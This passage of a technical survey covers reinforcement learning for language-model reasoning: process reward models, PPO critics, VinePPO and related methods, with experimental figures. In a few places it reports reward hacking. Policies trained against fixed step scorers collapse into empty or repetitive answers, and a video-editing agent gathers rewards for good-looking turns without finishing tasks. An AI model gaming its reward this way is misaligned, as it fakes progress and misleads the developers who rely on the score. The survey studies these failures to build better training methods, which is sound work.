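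*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) used the PRM from PURE to train a smaller policy, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with no correct answers available. Accuracy rose from 53.1 to 55.2 per cent by step 20, then fell to zero around step 40. Runs with two other PRMs also collapsed within 30 to 40 steps. The PURE PRM had lasted 270 steps in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, so how long a fixed scorer stays usable depends heavily on the policy and the training method.

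Published averages can hide such failures. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, the average for PURE runs that combined a supervised PRM with the checker's rewards on Qwen2.5-7B omits one of the three runs, which failed before its first checkpoint. When a run ended in reward hacking, the paper used the last checkpoint before the hacking. Such figures measure how good a policy became, not how reliably the scorer could train one.

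### Better scores, or less use of them

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) found that a step reward can help early in training and hurt later. It trained a video-editing agent with GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. A judge model scored the agent's turns. With a fixed weight on this process reward, the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result.

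Reducing the process reward's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 largely solved the problem. The average score on three types of task was then 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome rewards alone. The agent's behaviour looks more like exploitation than staleness, because it collected rewards for good-looking turns until it had used up its interaction budget. The timing alone would also fit staleness, and removing the process reward helps with either problem, so the improvement doesn't show which one was the cause.

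*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared several PRMs by training the same starting policy with each. Training used the PRM's scores only when every sampled solution to a problem was wrong, because the checker can't rank the solutions in that case. Most of the PRMs still led to lower average accuracy than GRPO without a PRM, and one supervised PRM left the policy worse than before training. Only the paper's own PRM gave a substantial improvement. The rule for using the scores was also the same in every run, so these differences reflect the quality of the PRMs.

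Training with a good enough step scorer can even work better than training on known answers. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained policies with a generative PRM, which writes out its reasoning before judging the steps. These policies averaged 41.13 per cent on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38 per cent for policies trained on the known answers and 34.0 per cent for policies trained with a PRM that judged the steps directly. Both PRMs judge correctness, so the seven-point gap between them comes from accuracy rather than staleness. Cheng and colleagues had suggested generative PRMs as a possible defence against empty answers and endless repetition.

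### Scorers that follow the policy

Other recent methods update the scorer throughout training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a policy to write critiques and a second model to predict rewards for them. Because the critiques change during training, each iteration first updates the second model on part of the data, then uses it to score the rest. *rePIRL* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of expert behaviour. Its PRM led to better results on all the mathematics benchmarks when the expert examples were supplemented with the policy's own correct solutions, but that experiment didn't compare an updated scorer with an old one.

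In *RTPO*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) train an agent's last turn first and work backwards, so that earlier turns aren't judged using outdated later behaviour. To judge an earlier turn, they sample several responses from the same point and let the already improved later turns finish the task. They note that a good early action can earn nothing if the agent makes a mistake later. Step labels go stale because they also depend on what the agent does later. Their method outperformed methods that assign credit to whole attempts by 21.50 per cent and methods that assign credit to turns by 10.76 per cent. These gains don't measure the benefit of current continuations alone, because the method also changes the order of training, the groups of attempts it compares and the context used to calculate probabilities.

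*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the errors. Its agent answers questions by searching for passages, reading them and checking claims. At some decisions, the training program returns to a saved state, tries both the agent's action and an alternative, and has the current policy finish the task from each. The difference in outcome, D, is a fresh sample of how much better the agent's action was than the alternative.

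Replaying every decision would cost too much, so a predictor trained on recent batches gives each action a provisional credit d. The program replays the action with probability q. If it does, the credit becomes

d + (D − d)/q

and if it doesn't, the credit remains d. Suppose d is 0.30, the true credit is 0.10 and q is 0.25. A replay changes the credit by (0.10 − 0.30)/0.25 = −0.80 on average. This happens a quarter of the time, so the overall average falls by 0.20, to the true value of 0.10. The correction removes the predictor's systematic error but adds noise, particularly when q is small.

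A comparison method replayed decisions on the same schedule but used a fitted score without the correction. Over eight paired runs, the corrected version got both the answer and the full supporting evidence right for 56.71 per cent of HotpotQA questions, compared with 52.52 per cent for the uncorrected version. On MuSiQue, another set of questions that require several passages, the figures were 36.82 and 32.96 per cent. Both methods learned from recent continuations, so staleness was probably small in both, and most of the gap of about four points comes from errors in the fitted score. Frequent updating did not make the fitted score accurate enough to use without the correction.

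The correction's effect after a single update was too small to detect. Starting from the same checkpoint with the same replay records, the corrected method gained 0.12 points more on HotpotQA and 0.36 more on MuSiQue than a version without the correction, and both confidence intervals included zero. A test of fresh labels would therefore need to run for many updates.

### The missing control

None of these experiments relabels the same prefixes with the current policy while keeping everything else fixed. To do so, a developer could pause training, save the policy and use the four combinations of prefixes and policies from the staleness check to build training sets of equal size:

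| | Labels from the original labelling policy | Labels from the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Old prefixes | A | B |
| New prefixes | C | D |

A is the usual fixed dataset, and D is what a normal round of retraining collects. The two differ in both text and labels. C and D differ only in their labels, so comparing them isolates the effect of stale labels for prefixes the policy now writes. Comparing A with B does the same for the old prefixes. Comparing A with C shows how much the PRM gains from seeing the new text with labels that still describe the old policy.

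The developer would train one PRM on each dataset, starting from the same initial weights, and then continue reinforcement learning from the saved policy separately with each PRM. All four runs need the same number of updates and the same way of turning scores into advantages, and each needs to be repeated with several random seeds. With 40,000 prefixes per dataset and eight rollouts per prefix, each new set of labels takes 320,000 completions. The developer already has dataset A, so the other three require 960,000.

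With eight rollouts, a label's standard error is 0.18 when the prefix's value is 0.5 and 0.11 when it is 0.9. Labels from an improved policy may therefore be less noisy as well as more current. A second comparison could use more rollouts for the noisier labels so that their precision matches. A prefix with a value of 0.5 would need about 22 rollouts to match the precision of eight at 0.9.

The trainer should record the checker's results in all four runs, even if they aren't part of the reward. If D leads to better policies than C, outdated labels were doing harm. If C and D perform alike but both beat A, the old PRM's main problem was unfamiliar text. If even the policy trained with D soon gives empty or repetitive answers, the score has a flaw that relabelling doesn't fix.

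## How does a PPO critic keep up with the policy, and how far does it lag?

A PPO critic goes out of date less than a frozen PRM does because it keeps training on the current policy's solutions. It still lags, since every policy update changes the values it has to predict. But experiments from 2026 suggest that lag is often the smaller problem. Critics have trouble telling good steps from bad ones even when the policy doesn't change.

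### The critic's labels and the order of updates

The critic is usually a language model about as large as the policy, with an output layer that produces a single number. Its prediction for prefix s is V_φ(s), where φ stands for its parameters. After the policy writes a solution and the checker marks it, the outcome reward R becomes the label for every prefix of that solution, down to the individual token. Training reduces the average, over all prefixes in the batch, of

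( V_φ(s_t) − R )²

The rest of the solution is one rollout from s_t, so the critic learns to estimate the current policy's value, just as a PRM trained on soft labels learns to estimate the value of the labelling policy.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, give the order of updates within one iteration:

1. The current policy writes a batch of solutions, and the checker marks them.
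2. The trainer computes the advantages and the critic's labels, using the critic as the previous iteration left it.
3. For each mini-batch, the trainer updates the policy with the clipped objective and the critic with the squared error. The advantages and labels stay fixed.

The advantages therefore come from a critic that has not yet trained on the batch. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, updates the critic before the policy but still uses the pre-update predictions to update the policy. This delay is useful because a critic that had already trained on the batch could memorise which solutions succeeded. Its predictions would then move towards R, the advantages R − V_φ(s_t) would shrink towards zero, and the baseline at s_t would depend on later steps.

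Some trainers compute the critic's labels by adding the advantage from generalised advantage estimation to the critic's old prediction. The label is then a weighted average of the outcome and the old critic's predictions for later prefixes. At λ = 0.95 with 100 tokens left, the outcome has a weight of 0.95^99, or about 0.006, so the critic learns almost entirely from its own earlier predictions. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by using λ = 1 for the critic's labels, even when they use a lower λ for the policy.

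The critic's estimates also depend on which solutions the trainer keeps. Suppose the policy finishes half of its solutions within the token limit and gets 80 per cent of those right. The true success rate is 0.40, but a critic trained only on finished solutions would learn 0.80. *EasyPPO* (2026) found that leaving truncated solutions out of both the policy's and the critic's data can let truncation increase while the success rate among finished solutions improves. It keeps them in the critic's data and leaves them out only for the policy.

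### How a critic differs from a frozen PRM

| | PPO critic | Frozen PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Whose value it estimates | The current policy's | The labelling policy's |
| Rollouts behind each label | 1 | N, often 8 |
| When the trainer refits it | With every batch | Never |
| How it enters the update | As a baseline, or combined with the outcome in generalised advantage estimation | Often as a reward for each step |

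When a prefix's value is 0.5, a label from a single rollout has a standard error of 0.5, compared with 0.18 for a label from eight rollouts. The critic partly compensates by training on a large number of labels. In a run from *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), each batch contains 1,024 solutions averaging about 2,000 tokens, so the critic gets about two million labelled prefixes per iteration. But these labels come from only 1,024 outcomes, and every prefix of a solution gets the same label. In a PRM dataset, each prefix has its own set of rollouts, so the labels can show where a solution went wrong.

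Refitting also takes a lot of computation. Shan and colleagues estimate that a critic as large as the policy adds 80 per cent to the computation in each iteration. A PRM needs labels and training only once, though it still has to score the new solutions.

The last row matters because an error in a baseline only adds noise, while the same error in a step reward can change what the policy learns.

### Starting from a fixed policy's values

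A critic that updates continually can still start out badly wrong. According to Yuan and colleagues, practitioners commonly initialise it from a reward model, which is trained to score complete responses at their last token and tends to score unfinished ones lower. As a critic, it therefore predicts higher values as the response nears its end, whether or not the reasoning has improved. This makes the advantages of early tokens too high. In their experiments, this bias led to much shorter solutions and lower accuracy.

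VC-PPO trains the critic before reinforcement learning begins. It freezes the starting policy, samples solutions from it and fits the critic to the outcomes with λ = 1. The critic then estimates value under a fixed policy, as a PRM trained on soft labels does, except that each label comes from one rollout. Reinforcement learning starts from the same policy, so the critic is not stale at first, and further updates let it follow the policy.

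Yuan and colleagues tested this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME problems, with a context limit of 8,000 tokens:

| Method | Accuracy on AIME |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 29.4% |
| The same, with λ = 1 for the critic's labels | 41.9% |
| GRPO, which has no critic | 35.8% |

During pretraining, the loss fell quickly and then more slowly. They think the critic was finding the right range of values in the fast phase and learning which tokens help in the slow phase. Stopping pretraining after 50 steps led to an accuracy of 20.6 per cent, compared with 30.1 per cent after 100 steps and 25.1 per cent after 150. They suggest that the longest run overfitted, but with one score per setting, the drop could also be chance.

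*VAPO* (2025), which shares some authors with VC-PPO, found a similar effect. Its full method reached 60 per cent on AIME 2024, but only about 11 per cent without critic pretraining. Both results show the benefit of starting with values for the right policy, but not how well the critic keeps up as that policy changes.

*T1* also pretrains its critic for one pass through the training problems, but trains the policy at the same time. It then discards the trained policy and keeps the critic. So the main run starts with a critic that has learned partly from a more trained policy than the one it now evaluates.

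### Why a refitted critic still lags

*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) describes a cycle in which the critic learns from targets that drift as the policy changes, and its lag then affects the next policy update through the advantages.

The critic takes only a few gradient steps on each batch, so it closes only part of the gap between its prediction and the current value. Suppose the value of a typical prefix rises by 0.002 per iteration and each critic update closes a tenth of the gap. The gap grows until each update removes as much as the policy's improvement adds, at 0.002/0.1 = 0.02. If each update closed only 2 per cent of the gap, it would level off at about 0.10. By comparison, a frozen PRM would be 0.40 too low after 200 iterations.

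A higher learning rate for the critic can reduce the lag. Yuan and colleagues set it at twice the policy's rate, and *T1* set it at 15 times. In *T1*'s trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the ratio from 10 to 20 lifted the critic's explained variance from −39 to 0.11. Explained variance is the share of the variation in returns that the critic predicts, and a negative value means that predicting a constant would have been more accurate. But the labels are single outcomes, so a critic that learns too fast will also fit their noise.

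The policy rarely generates the same long prefix twice, so the critic can't rely on seeing a prefix again to correct its prediction. It has to generalize from the text in one batch to different text in the next. Rare kinds of solution get few updates, so the critic is likely to lag furthest behind on them.

### Much of the error remains when the policy stands still

*TPPO* uses rollout estimates at fixed points in each solution to check whether a critic's predictions move in the right direction from one point to the next. An ordinary PPO critic got the direction right 50.34 per cent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91 per cent at the last, no better than chance. In one example, the policy went from a correct step, sin²x = 0, to the false claim that x = 0 was the only solution. The rollout estimate fell by 0.992, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

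The decline during training could be a sign of lag, but a critic can also fail without it. Wang and colleagues trained a critic with the policy frozen, and it got the direction of changes right only 50.51 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 49.15 to 51.79). Some changes are too small for the rollouts to show their direction, which would pull even a perfect critic's score towards 50 per cent. But counting only changes with a signal-to-noise ratio above 1 raised the score to just 51.19 per cent, so most of this failure is approximation error.

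Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, a paper with several of the same authors, found that the critic's predictions stay fairly flat within a solution while the values estimated from rollouts jump up and down. They trace part of this to the labels. Let v_t be the prediction at token t, and v̄ the average prediction over a solution of T tokens. Since every token has the label R, the loss for that solution splits into two parts:

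(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)²

The last term penalises any variation within the solution, but over many solutions, predicting the true values still gives a lower average error than predicting the same value at every step. At a prefix with a value of 0.9, a prediction of 0.9 has an average squared error of 0.09, and a prediction of 0.5 has an error of 0.25. With unlimited data, a flexible enough critic would therefore learn the true values. In a finite run, however, it has to learn the differences between steps from noisy outcomes, while each solution pulls its predictions together. Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring tokens produce similar gradients, so millions of labels contain less information than their number suggests.

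To remedy this, they apply the loss at only a few well-separated tokens per solution. This lowered the critic's squared error by 36 per cent when measured 30 per cent of the way through the solution, by 11 per cent at 60 per cent of the way, and by 21 per cent at 90 per cent.

*TPPO* instead has the critic output the change in the log-odds of success at each token and add these changes up. This form comes from Bayes' rule, by which each token multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of its probability in successful continuations to its probability in failed ones. If the value is 0.5 and a token is three times as likely in successful continuations as in failed ones, the odds go from 1 to 3 and the value rises to 0.75. With the policy frozen, the TPPO critic got the direction of the change right 52.71 per cent of the time, compared with 50.70 per cent for an ordinary critic trained with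 the same loss.

That gain is small, but policies trained with TPPO scored higher on mathematics than those trained with PPO, by 7.0 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points with an 8-billion-parameter model. With λ = 1, the difference between the advantages of two neighbouring tokens equals the change in the critic's prediction, so if the prediction moves in the wrong direction, the worse token gets more credit in that solution. These errors average out, as with any baseline, but they can add considerable noise to a batch of limited size.

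### Giving the value model the policy's record

An ordinary critic has to change its parameters whenever the policy improves. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a value model, also called V0, a list of 256 problems the policy has recently tried, with the results. The model uses this list to predict the policy's chance of success on another problem, so its predictions can change with the policy while its parameters stay fixed.

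To test it, they trained three policies with GRPO, saved about 247 checkpoints of each and estimated success rates from ten rollouts per problem. They compared V0 with several alternatives, including:

- **Previous epoch.** This appears to be the policy's success rate on the same problem in the last pass through the data. The paper doesn't define it with the other methods, but describes such a rate in a later experiment.
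- **Ordinary critic.** A language model of the same type as the policy learns first from the starting policy's results, then trains for five passes over new results at every step.
- **Retrained critic.** A new value model trains from scratch at every step.

The ranges below cover the three policies. AUC is the probability that, at one checkpoint, a method gives a higher prediction to a problem the policy usually solves than to one it usually fails. Pairwise accuracy is how often a method correctly predicts which of two checkpoints does better on the same problem.

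| Method | AUC, first epoch | AUC, all epochs | Pairwise accuracy | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous epoch | none | 0.73–0.86 | 0.37–0.43 | 0.33–0.78 |
| Ordinary critic | 0.64–0.73 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.55–0.68 | 0.10–0.14 |
| Retrained critic | 0.69–0.77 | 0.70–0.76 | 0.79–0.88 | 0.14–0.21 |
| V0 | 0.88–0.89 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.88–0.96 | 0.07–0.10 |

The errors in the first row are suspiciously large. Always predicting 0.5 gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25 when the true rates lie between 0 and 1, and a method that ranks problems this well should beat a constant guess. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so these calibration figures don't reliably measure how quickly a success rate goes out of date.

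The ordinary critic appears to lag behind the policy. It ranks problems by difficulty better than the retrained critic does, but is much worse at predicting which checkpoint will do better on a given problem. It has already trained on many of the problems, so it has probably learned which are hard while adjusting only slowly to the policy's improvement. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can score well on pairwise accuracy, the measure of those checkpoint predictions, using only each checkpoint's overall strength and no information about individual problems.

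On problems the value models had never trained on, the ordinary critic's AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.56, close to chance, while V0's was between 0.69 and 0.71. Much of the ordinary critic's apparent skill therefore came from training on the same problems it was tested on.

V0 needs a fairly long record of past results. In a separate comparison, its AUC was 0.54 with 32 results and 0.71 with 256. All these predictions are for whole problems, before the policy has written anything, so they show how well a method follows the policy's general improvement but not whether it can follow changes in value between steps.

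Zhang and colleagues give one example about a partial solution, and it resembles the Fermat case. Models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters wrote almost the same correct opening to a problem about complex numbers, but only the larger one finished it correctly. The paper raises this as an objection to DVPO, whose frozen value model infers the policy's ability from the text.

*V0.5* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a retrained version of V0 as a baseline, but checks it against new rollouts. With four rollouts per problem, the baseline is V0's prediction alone if that is within 25 percentage points of the observed success rate. If V0 predicts 20 per cent and three of the four rollouts succeed, the baseline rises to about 64 per cent, closer to the observed 75 per cent, and the trainer may sample more solutions. Even without the extra sampling, four or eight rollouts per problem led to better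 policies than GRPO with sixteen. With one or two, training failed to converge. This method also works on whole problems, and a version for steps is left for future work.

### A critic that reasons before it scores

Shan and colleagues' critic, GenAC, scores partial solutions. It is a language model that reads the problem and the solution so far, writes out its reasoning and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the trainer divides by ten. The prompt also describes the policy, for example as an 8-billion-parameter model with an average success rate of 0.29. The trainer updates this rate using a running average of recent outcomes.

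They argue that a critic needs to reason because some value functions take more sequential computational steps than a transformer can perform in a single pass. They prove this only for specially constructed tasks, so the proof doesn't establish that it holds for mathematics solutions. They also tested the idea more directly by freezing Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy and training critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its values, with ten random seeds for each size. Ordinary critics didn't become reliably more accurate with size, and their errors varied widely between seeds. Critics that wrote out their reasoning improved with size and varied less.

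GenAC first trains its critic on examples of reasoning written by GPT-5. The critic then trains on solutions from the frozen policy, with a reward of 1 − (R − v)², where v is its prediction and R is 1 if the solution is right and 0 if it is wrong. If it predicts 0.7, its reward is 0.91 for a right solution and 0.51 for a wrong one. Finally, the critic trains alongside the policy. It makes its predictions one mini-batch at a time, so it has already learned from earlier mini-batches when it makes predictions for later ones.

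With the policy still frozen, the critic's mean squared error was 0.053, compared with 0.067 for an ordinary critic. Each reference value came from 16 rollouts, whose sampling noise accounts for at most 0.016 of either figure. In a test closer to what PPO needs, the critics had to find the best of several possible next segments after the same prefix:

| Candidates | Random choice | Ordinary critic | GenAC |
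|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Removing the description of the policy from the prompt raised the trained critic's error from 0.051 to 0.058. For GPT-5, which had no training on this policy, the error rose from 0.129 to 0.164. But the policy stayed the same throughout this test, so a trained critic could have learned its success rate from the outcomes. The description helped, but the test doesn't show whether it reduces lag when the policy is changing. That would require comparing critics with and without the description at later checkpoints.

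A policy trained with GenAC for 200 steps of reinforcement learning averaged 51.90 per cent accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. VC-PPO averaged 50.85 per cent over three runs, the best of which reached 51.23, and GRPO averaged 49.96. Shan and colleagues ran GenAC only once, so its lead of about one point over VC-PPO is tentative. Each GenAC iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation as a PPO iteration, mainly because the critic generated about 300 tokens of reasoning for every 120 tokens of the policy's solution.

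## How does VinePPO compute current values without a learned model?

VinePPO estimates the current policy's values by drawing new rollouts from that policy at every training iteration. It keeps PPO's clipped objective but has no critic, so it doesn't need to train a model to predict the values or update one as the policy changes. Kazemnejad and colleagues presented the method at ICML 2025.

### The algorithm

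With the settings of their experiments, one iteration goes as follows:

1. The current policy writes eight solutions to each of 64 problems, and the checker marks all 512.
2. A script cuts each solution into steps. For GSM8K it cuts at line breaks. For MATH it also cuts at punctuation outside formulas, and it tries to divide any step longer than 100 characters, for example at an equals sign.
3. At the bare problem and after every step except the last, the program feeds the text so far back to the current policy, which finishes the solution K times. The default is K = 9.
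4. The share of right answers among the K rollouts is the estimated value of that prefix, V̂(s).
5. The advantage of a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. For the last step, the outcome reward replaces the estimate after it. Every token in a step gets the step's advantage.
6. PPO updates the policy on the 512 original solutions. The extra rollouts never serve as training text, and the next iteration draws new ones.

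The idea comes from the "vine" variant of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a 2015 predecessor of PPO, which also estimates values by running the policy from states in the middle of an episode. This requires an environment that can return to those states, and few reinforcement learning environments can. Gym, a standard software interface for them, resets only to the start of an episode. With text, returning to a state only requires entering the prefix again.

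### Why the update is unbiased

The rollouts after a step are fresh samples from the current policy, so V̂(s_{t+1}) equals V^π(s_{t+1}) on average. The rollouts before the step do not depend on which step the policy went on to write, so V̂(s_t) acts as a baseline and drops out of the expected update. This gives

E( ∇log π(a_t|s_t) · [ V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t) ] ) = E( ∇log π(a_t|s_t) · A^π(s_t, a_t) )

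The result holds for any K, because an average of K rollouts has the same expected value as a single one. With K = 1, every estimate is 0 or 1 and every advantage is −1, 0 or +1, but the resulting updates are correct on average. Hard labels would not work, because their average is higher than the value. VinePPO uses the one-step advantage, which passes on any bias in the values after the step, but its estimates of those values are unbiased.

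Giving every token in a step the same advantage is also consistent with this result. The log-probability of a step is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so using one advantage for all of them treats the whole step as one action.

In practice the match is not exact. The argument covers the first update on a batch, before clipping takes effect, and the program also rescales the advantages to mean zero and variance one. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) adds that the estimates are unbiased only for the sampling procedure that produced them. Entering a prefix again can differ slightly from resuming the original generation, for instance if the cut text splits into different tokens.

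### One solution with nine rollouts per prefix

Take the train problem again: 150 km out at 60 km/h, then back at 50 km/h, with a right answer of about 54.5 km/h. Suppose the current policy writes the same flawed solution as before, and its own rollouts give these counts:

| Prefix ends after | Right answers | Estimated value | Advantage of the step | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bare problem | 6 of 9 | 0.67 | | |
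| 1. "The way out takes 2.5 hours." | 7 of 9 | 0.78 | +0.11 | 0.21 |
| 2. "The way back takes 3 hours." | 8 of 9 | 0.89 | +0.11 | 0.17 |
| 3. "The average speed is the mean of 60 and 50." | 2 of 9 | 0.22 | −0.67 | 0.17 |
| 4. "So the answer is 55 km/h." | solution complete | 0 | −0.22 | 0.14 |

The advantages add up to −0.67, which is the outcome minus the estimated value of the problem before any steps. GRPO would give all four steps the same negative weight, making the two correct ones less probable. VinePPO assigns most of the negative advantage to step 3. The small positive advantages of steps 1 and 2 are well within the sampling noise of the rollouts.

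An error in one value estimate shifts the advantages of the steps before and after it in opposite directions. If only six of the nine rollouts after step 2 had succeeded, step 2 would have an advantage of −0.11 and step 3 of −0.44. Kazemnejad and colleagues give an example in which the policy had to write (4 + 3c)/7 + 2 as a single fraction. Writing 2 as 14/7 got an advantage of −0.3, and combining the fractions on the next line got +0.4, though they remark that neither step was really a mistake or an insight. A single low estimate between the two lines may have produced this pattern.

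In another example, the advantages locate a real error. The problem gives f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x and asks for g(4). The policy set out to find f(4) instead of the x for which f(x) = 4, and that step got an advantage of −0.6.

The sampling is the same as for rollout-estimated step labels. The differences lie in what surrounds it:

| | PRM trained on rollout labels | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|
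| Who finishes the prefixes | The labelling policy | The current policy |
| When | Once, before training | At every iteration |
| What happens to the success rates | A model learns to predict them | They go straight into the advantages |
| Main errors as estimates of the current value | Approximation error and staleness | Sampling noise |

VinePPO can't reuse its rollouts, because each estimate applies to one prefix in one iteration, whereas a PRM can score prefixes it has never seen. If each solution has eight steps, an iteration takes 512 × 8 × 9 = 36,864 extra completions. The MATH runs lasted 1,000 iterations, and at that rate VinePPO would have matched the eight million completions behind Xie and colleagues' labels after about 220.

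### Testing the critic against 256 rollouts

To check how accurate PPO's critic was, Kazemnejad and colleagues drew 256 rollouts from each test prefix and used the success rate as the true value. This estimate has a standard error of at most 0.03. Their main results are for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH.

The critics had trained well by the usual measure, explained variance, which was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the experiments when measured against the true values. But the share of their predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and reached only about 65 per cent. For VinePPO's estimates, that share was between 70 and 90 per cent throughout training. The critics often gave high values to prefixes from which the policy almost never succeeded, and low values to prefixes from which it nearly always did.

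The VinePPO paper also tests whether each method gives its highest value to the best of five possible next steps sampled from the same prefix. The critic stayed close to the 20 per cent accuracy of random choice for most of training, while VinePPO picked the best step with high accuracy.

A critic can have high explained variance and still rank steps poorly, because most of the variation in values may come from differences between problems. Suppose two prefixes of an easy problem have values of 1.0 and 0.8, and two prefixes of a hard problem have values of 0.2 and 0. A critic that predicts 0.9 for both prefixes of the easy problem and 0.1 for both prefixes of the hard one has an explained variance of 0.94, but its predictions don't distinguish better steps from worse ones in either problem.

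The comparison favours VinePPO to some extent, because its estimates and the true values come from the same procedure with different numbers of rollouts. Nine rollouts can only give multiples of 1/9, so for a true value between 0.2 and 0.8, at most one possible count falls within the tolerance of 0.05, and that count comes up less than a third of the time. VinePPO could therefore reach 70 to 90 per cent accuracy only if most prefixes had values near 0 or 1. This makes the critic's errors look worse, since many of them must be on prefixes whose outcome was nearly settled.

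The critic's errors grew towards the end of a solution, while VinePPO's shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic can rely on memory early in a solution, where the text resembles its training data, but that later steps are too varied for this. Rollout estimates become more accurate because the policy becomes more predictable as the solution goes on.

### Results of training

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K and on MATH. They tuned the settings for PPO and reused them for VinePPO, changing only the advantage calculation. VinePPO reached the highest test accuracy with both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO, RLOO and two methods that don't use reinforcement learning. Its lead was larger on MATH, the harder dataset. When training DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH at a sampling temperature of 1.0, which makes solutions more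 varied, PPO diverged, while VinePPO converged faster than at lower temperatures.

The time measurements are for MATH:

| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average iteration, PPO | 80 s | 312 s |
| Average iteration, VinePPO | 380 s | 583 s |
| Reduction in steps to reach PPO's best accuracy | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction in time to reach it | 3.0 times | 1.51 times |

For the larger model, these figures are consistent. For the smaller one, taking nine times fewer steps, each 4.75 times as long, would cut the time by a factor of only 1.9, so the reported 3.0 can be right only if the iterations up to that point were faster than average. VinePPO also saves the 112 GB of memory that a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimizer take up.

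PPO's λ had been tuned to 1, so the critic served only as a baseline and its errors did not bias the updates. VinePPO must therefore have outperformed PPO in these experiments mainly because its updates were less noisy, even though Kazemnejad and colleagues emphasise the bias in the critic's predictions.

Some of that noise would remain even with a perfect critic, because PPO's advantage still depends on the outcome of a single solution. Suppose the value is 0.5 both before and after a step. The outcome minus a perfect baseline has a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between two VinePPO estimates has a standard deviation of 0.71 with K = 1, 0.41 with K = 3 and 0.24 with K = 9.

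In tests with RhoMath 1.1B, accuracy rose as K went from 1 to 3 to 9. On MATH, a higher K also saved time overall, although each iteration took longer.

Better critics might narrow the gap. Kazemnejad and colleagues' list of PPO techniques does not include VC-PPO's critic pretraining, which made a large difference in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), a survey that covers VC-PPO and VAPO, argues that a well-trained value model gives less noisy estimates than rollouts and can generalize across solutions. *TPPO* improves the critic instead, which requires no extra rollouts.

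### Cheaper ways to use rollouts

VinePPO's cost rises steeply with the length of a solution. Suppose a solution has H steps of equal length and each rollout is as long as the rest of the solution. The rollouts from the bare problem then write H steps each, those after step 1 write H − 1, and so on down to one step. In total they contain

K(H + 1)/2

times as many tokens as the solution itself. With eight steps and K = 9, that is about 40 times as many. VinePPO's iterations still took only about twice as long as PPO's with the 7-billion-parameter model, since its inference software generated up to 30,000 tokens a second. But a solution with 100 steps of 100 tokens each would need 4.5 million tokens of rollouts. At the same speed, a batch of 512 such solutions would take more than 21 hours.

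One remedy is to use fewer prefixes. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides a solution into segments that each contain five tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 0.9. The value is more likely to change at these tokens than at those the policy gave a probability near 1. The method, SPO-chain, draws nine rollouts at each boundary and applies the segment's advantage only to the low-probability tokens. With RhoMath 1.1B on GSM8K, it reached 56.7 per cent accuracy, beating VinePPO while taking less time to generate samples. With DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, it performed about as well as VinePPO with far fewer boundaries. Guo and colleagues took the VinePPO accuracies from the original paper rather than repeating those runs.

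One of their tests raises doubts about how much of the gain in such methods comes from step values:

| Accuracy on GSM8K | All tokens | Only uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| SPO-chain | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Rollouts at segment boundaries add 9.3 points when both methods train on all tokens, but only 3.1 when both train only on uncertain tokens. Leaving most tokens out of the update also achieved much of the gain that seemed to come from better credit assignment.

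GRPO may also distinguish between steps more than it seems to. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, consider solutions that begin with the same tokens. If three solutions share an opening and two are right, the opening appears in the update three times, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. This has the same effect as giving it a reward of 2/3 each time, which is a rollout estimate of its value. They prove this for training with one update per batch and find that shared openings are common in practice. But once a solution diverges from all the others, its remaining tokens get a reward based only on its own outcome.

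Trees of solutions create such overlaps deliberately, and they also put the rollouts to use as training text. In SPO-tree, which Guo and colleagues designed for long solutions, the policy writes six openings of fixed length, continues each in six ways and finishes each of those in six ways. That gives 216 solutions. The value of a node is the average of the values of its branches, and a segment's advantage is its value minus the average for the segments that start from the same point. They did not compare this method with VinePPO on long solutions because they considered VinePPO impractical there. Their results for a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH500 were:

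| Token limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

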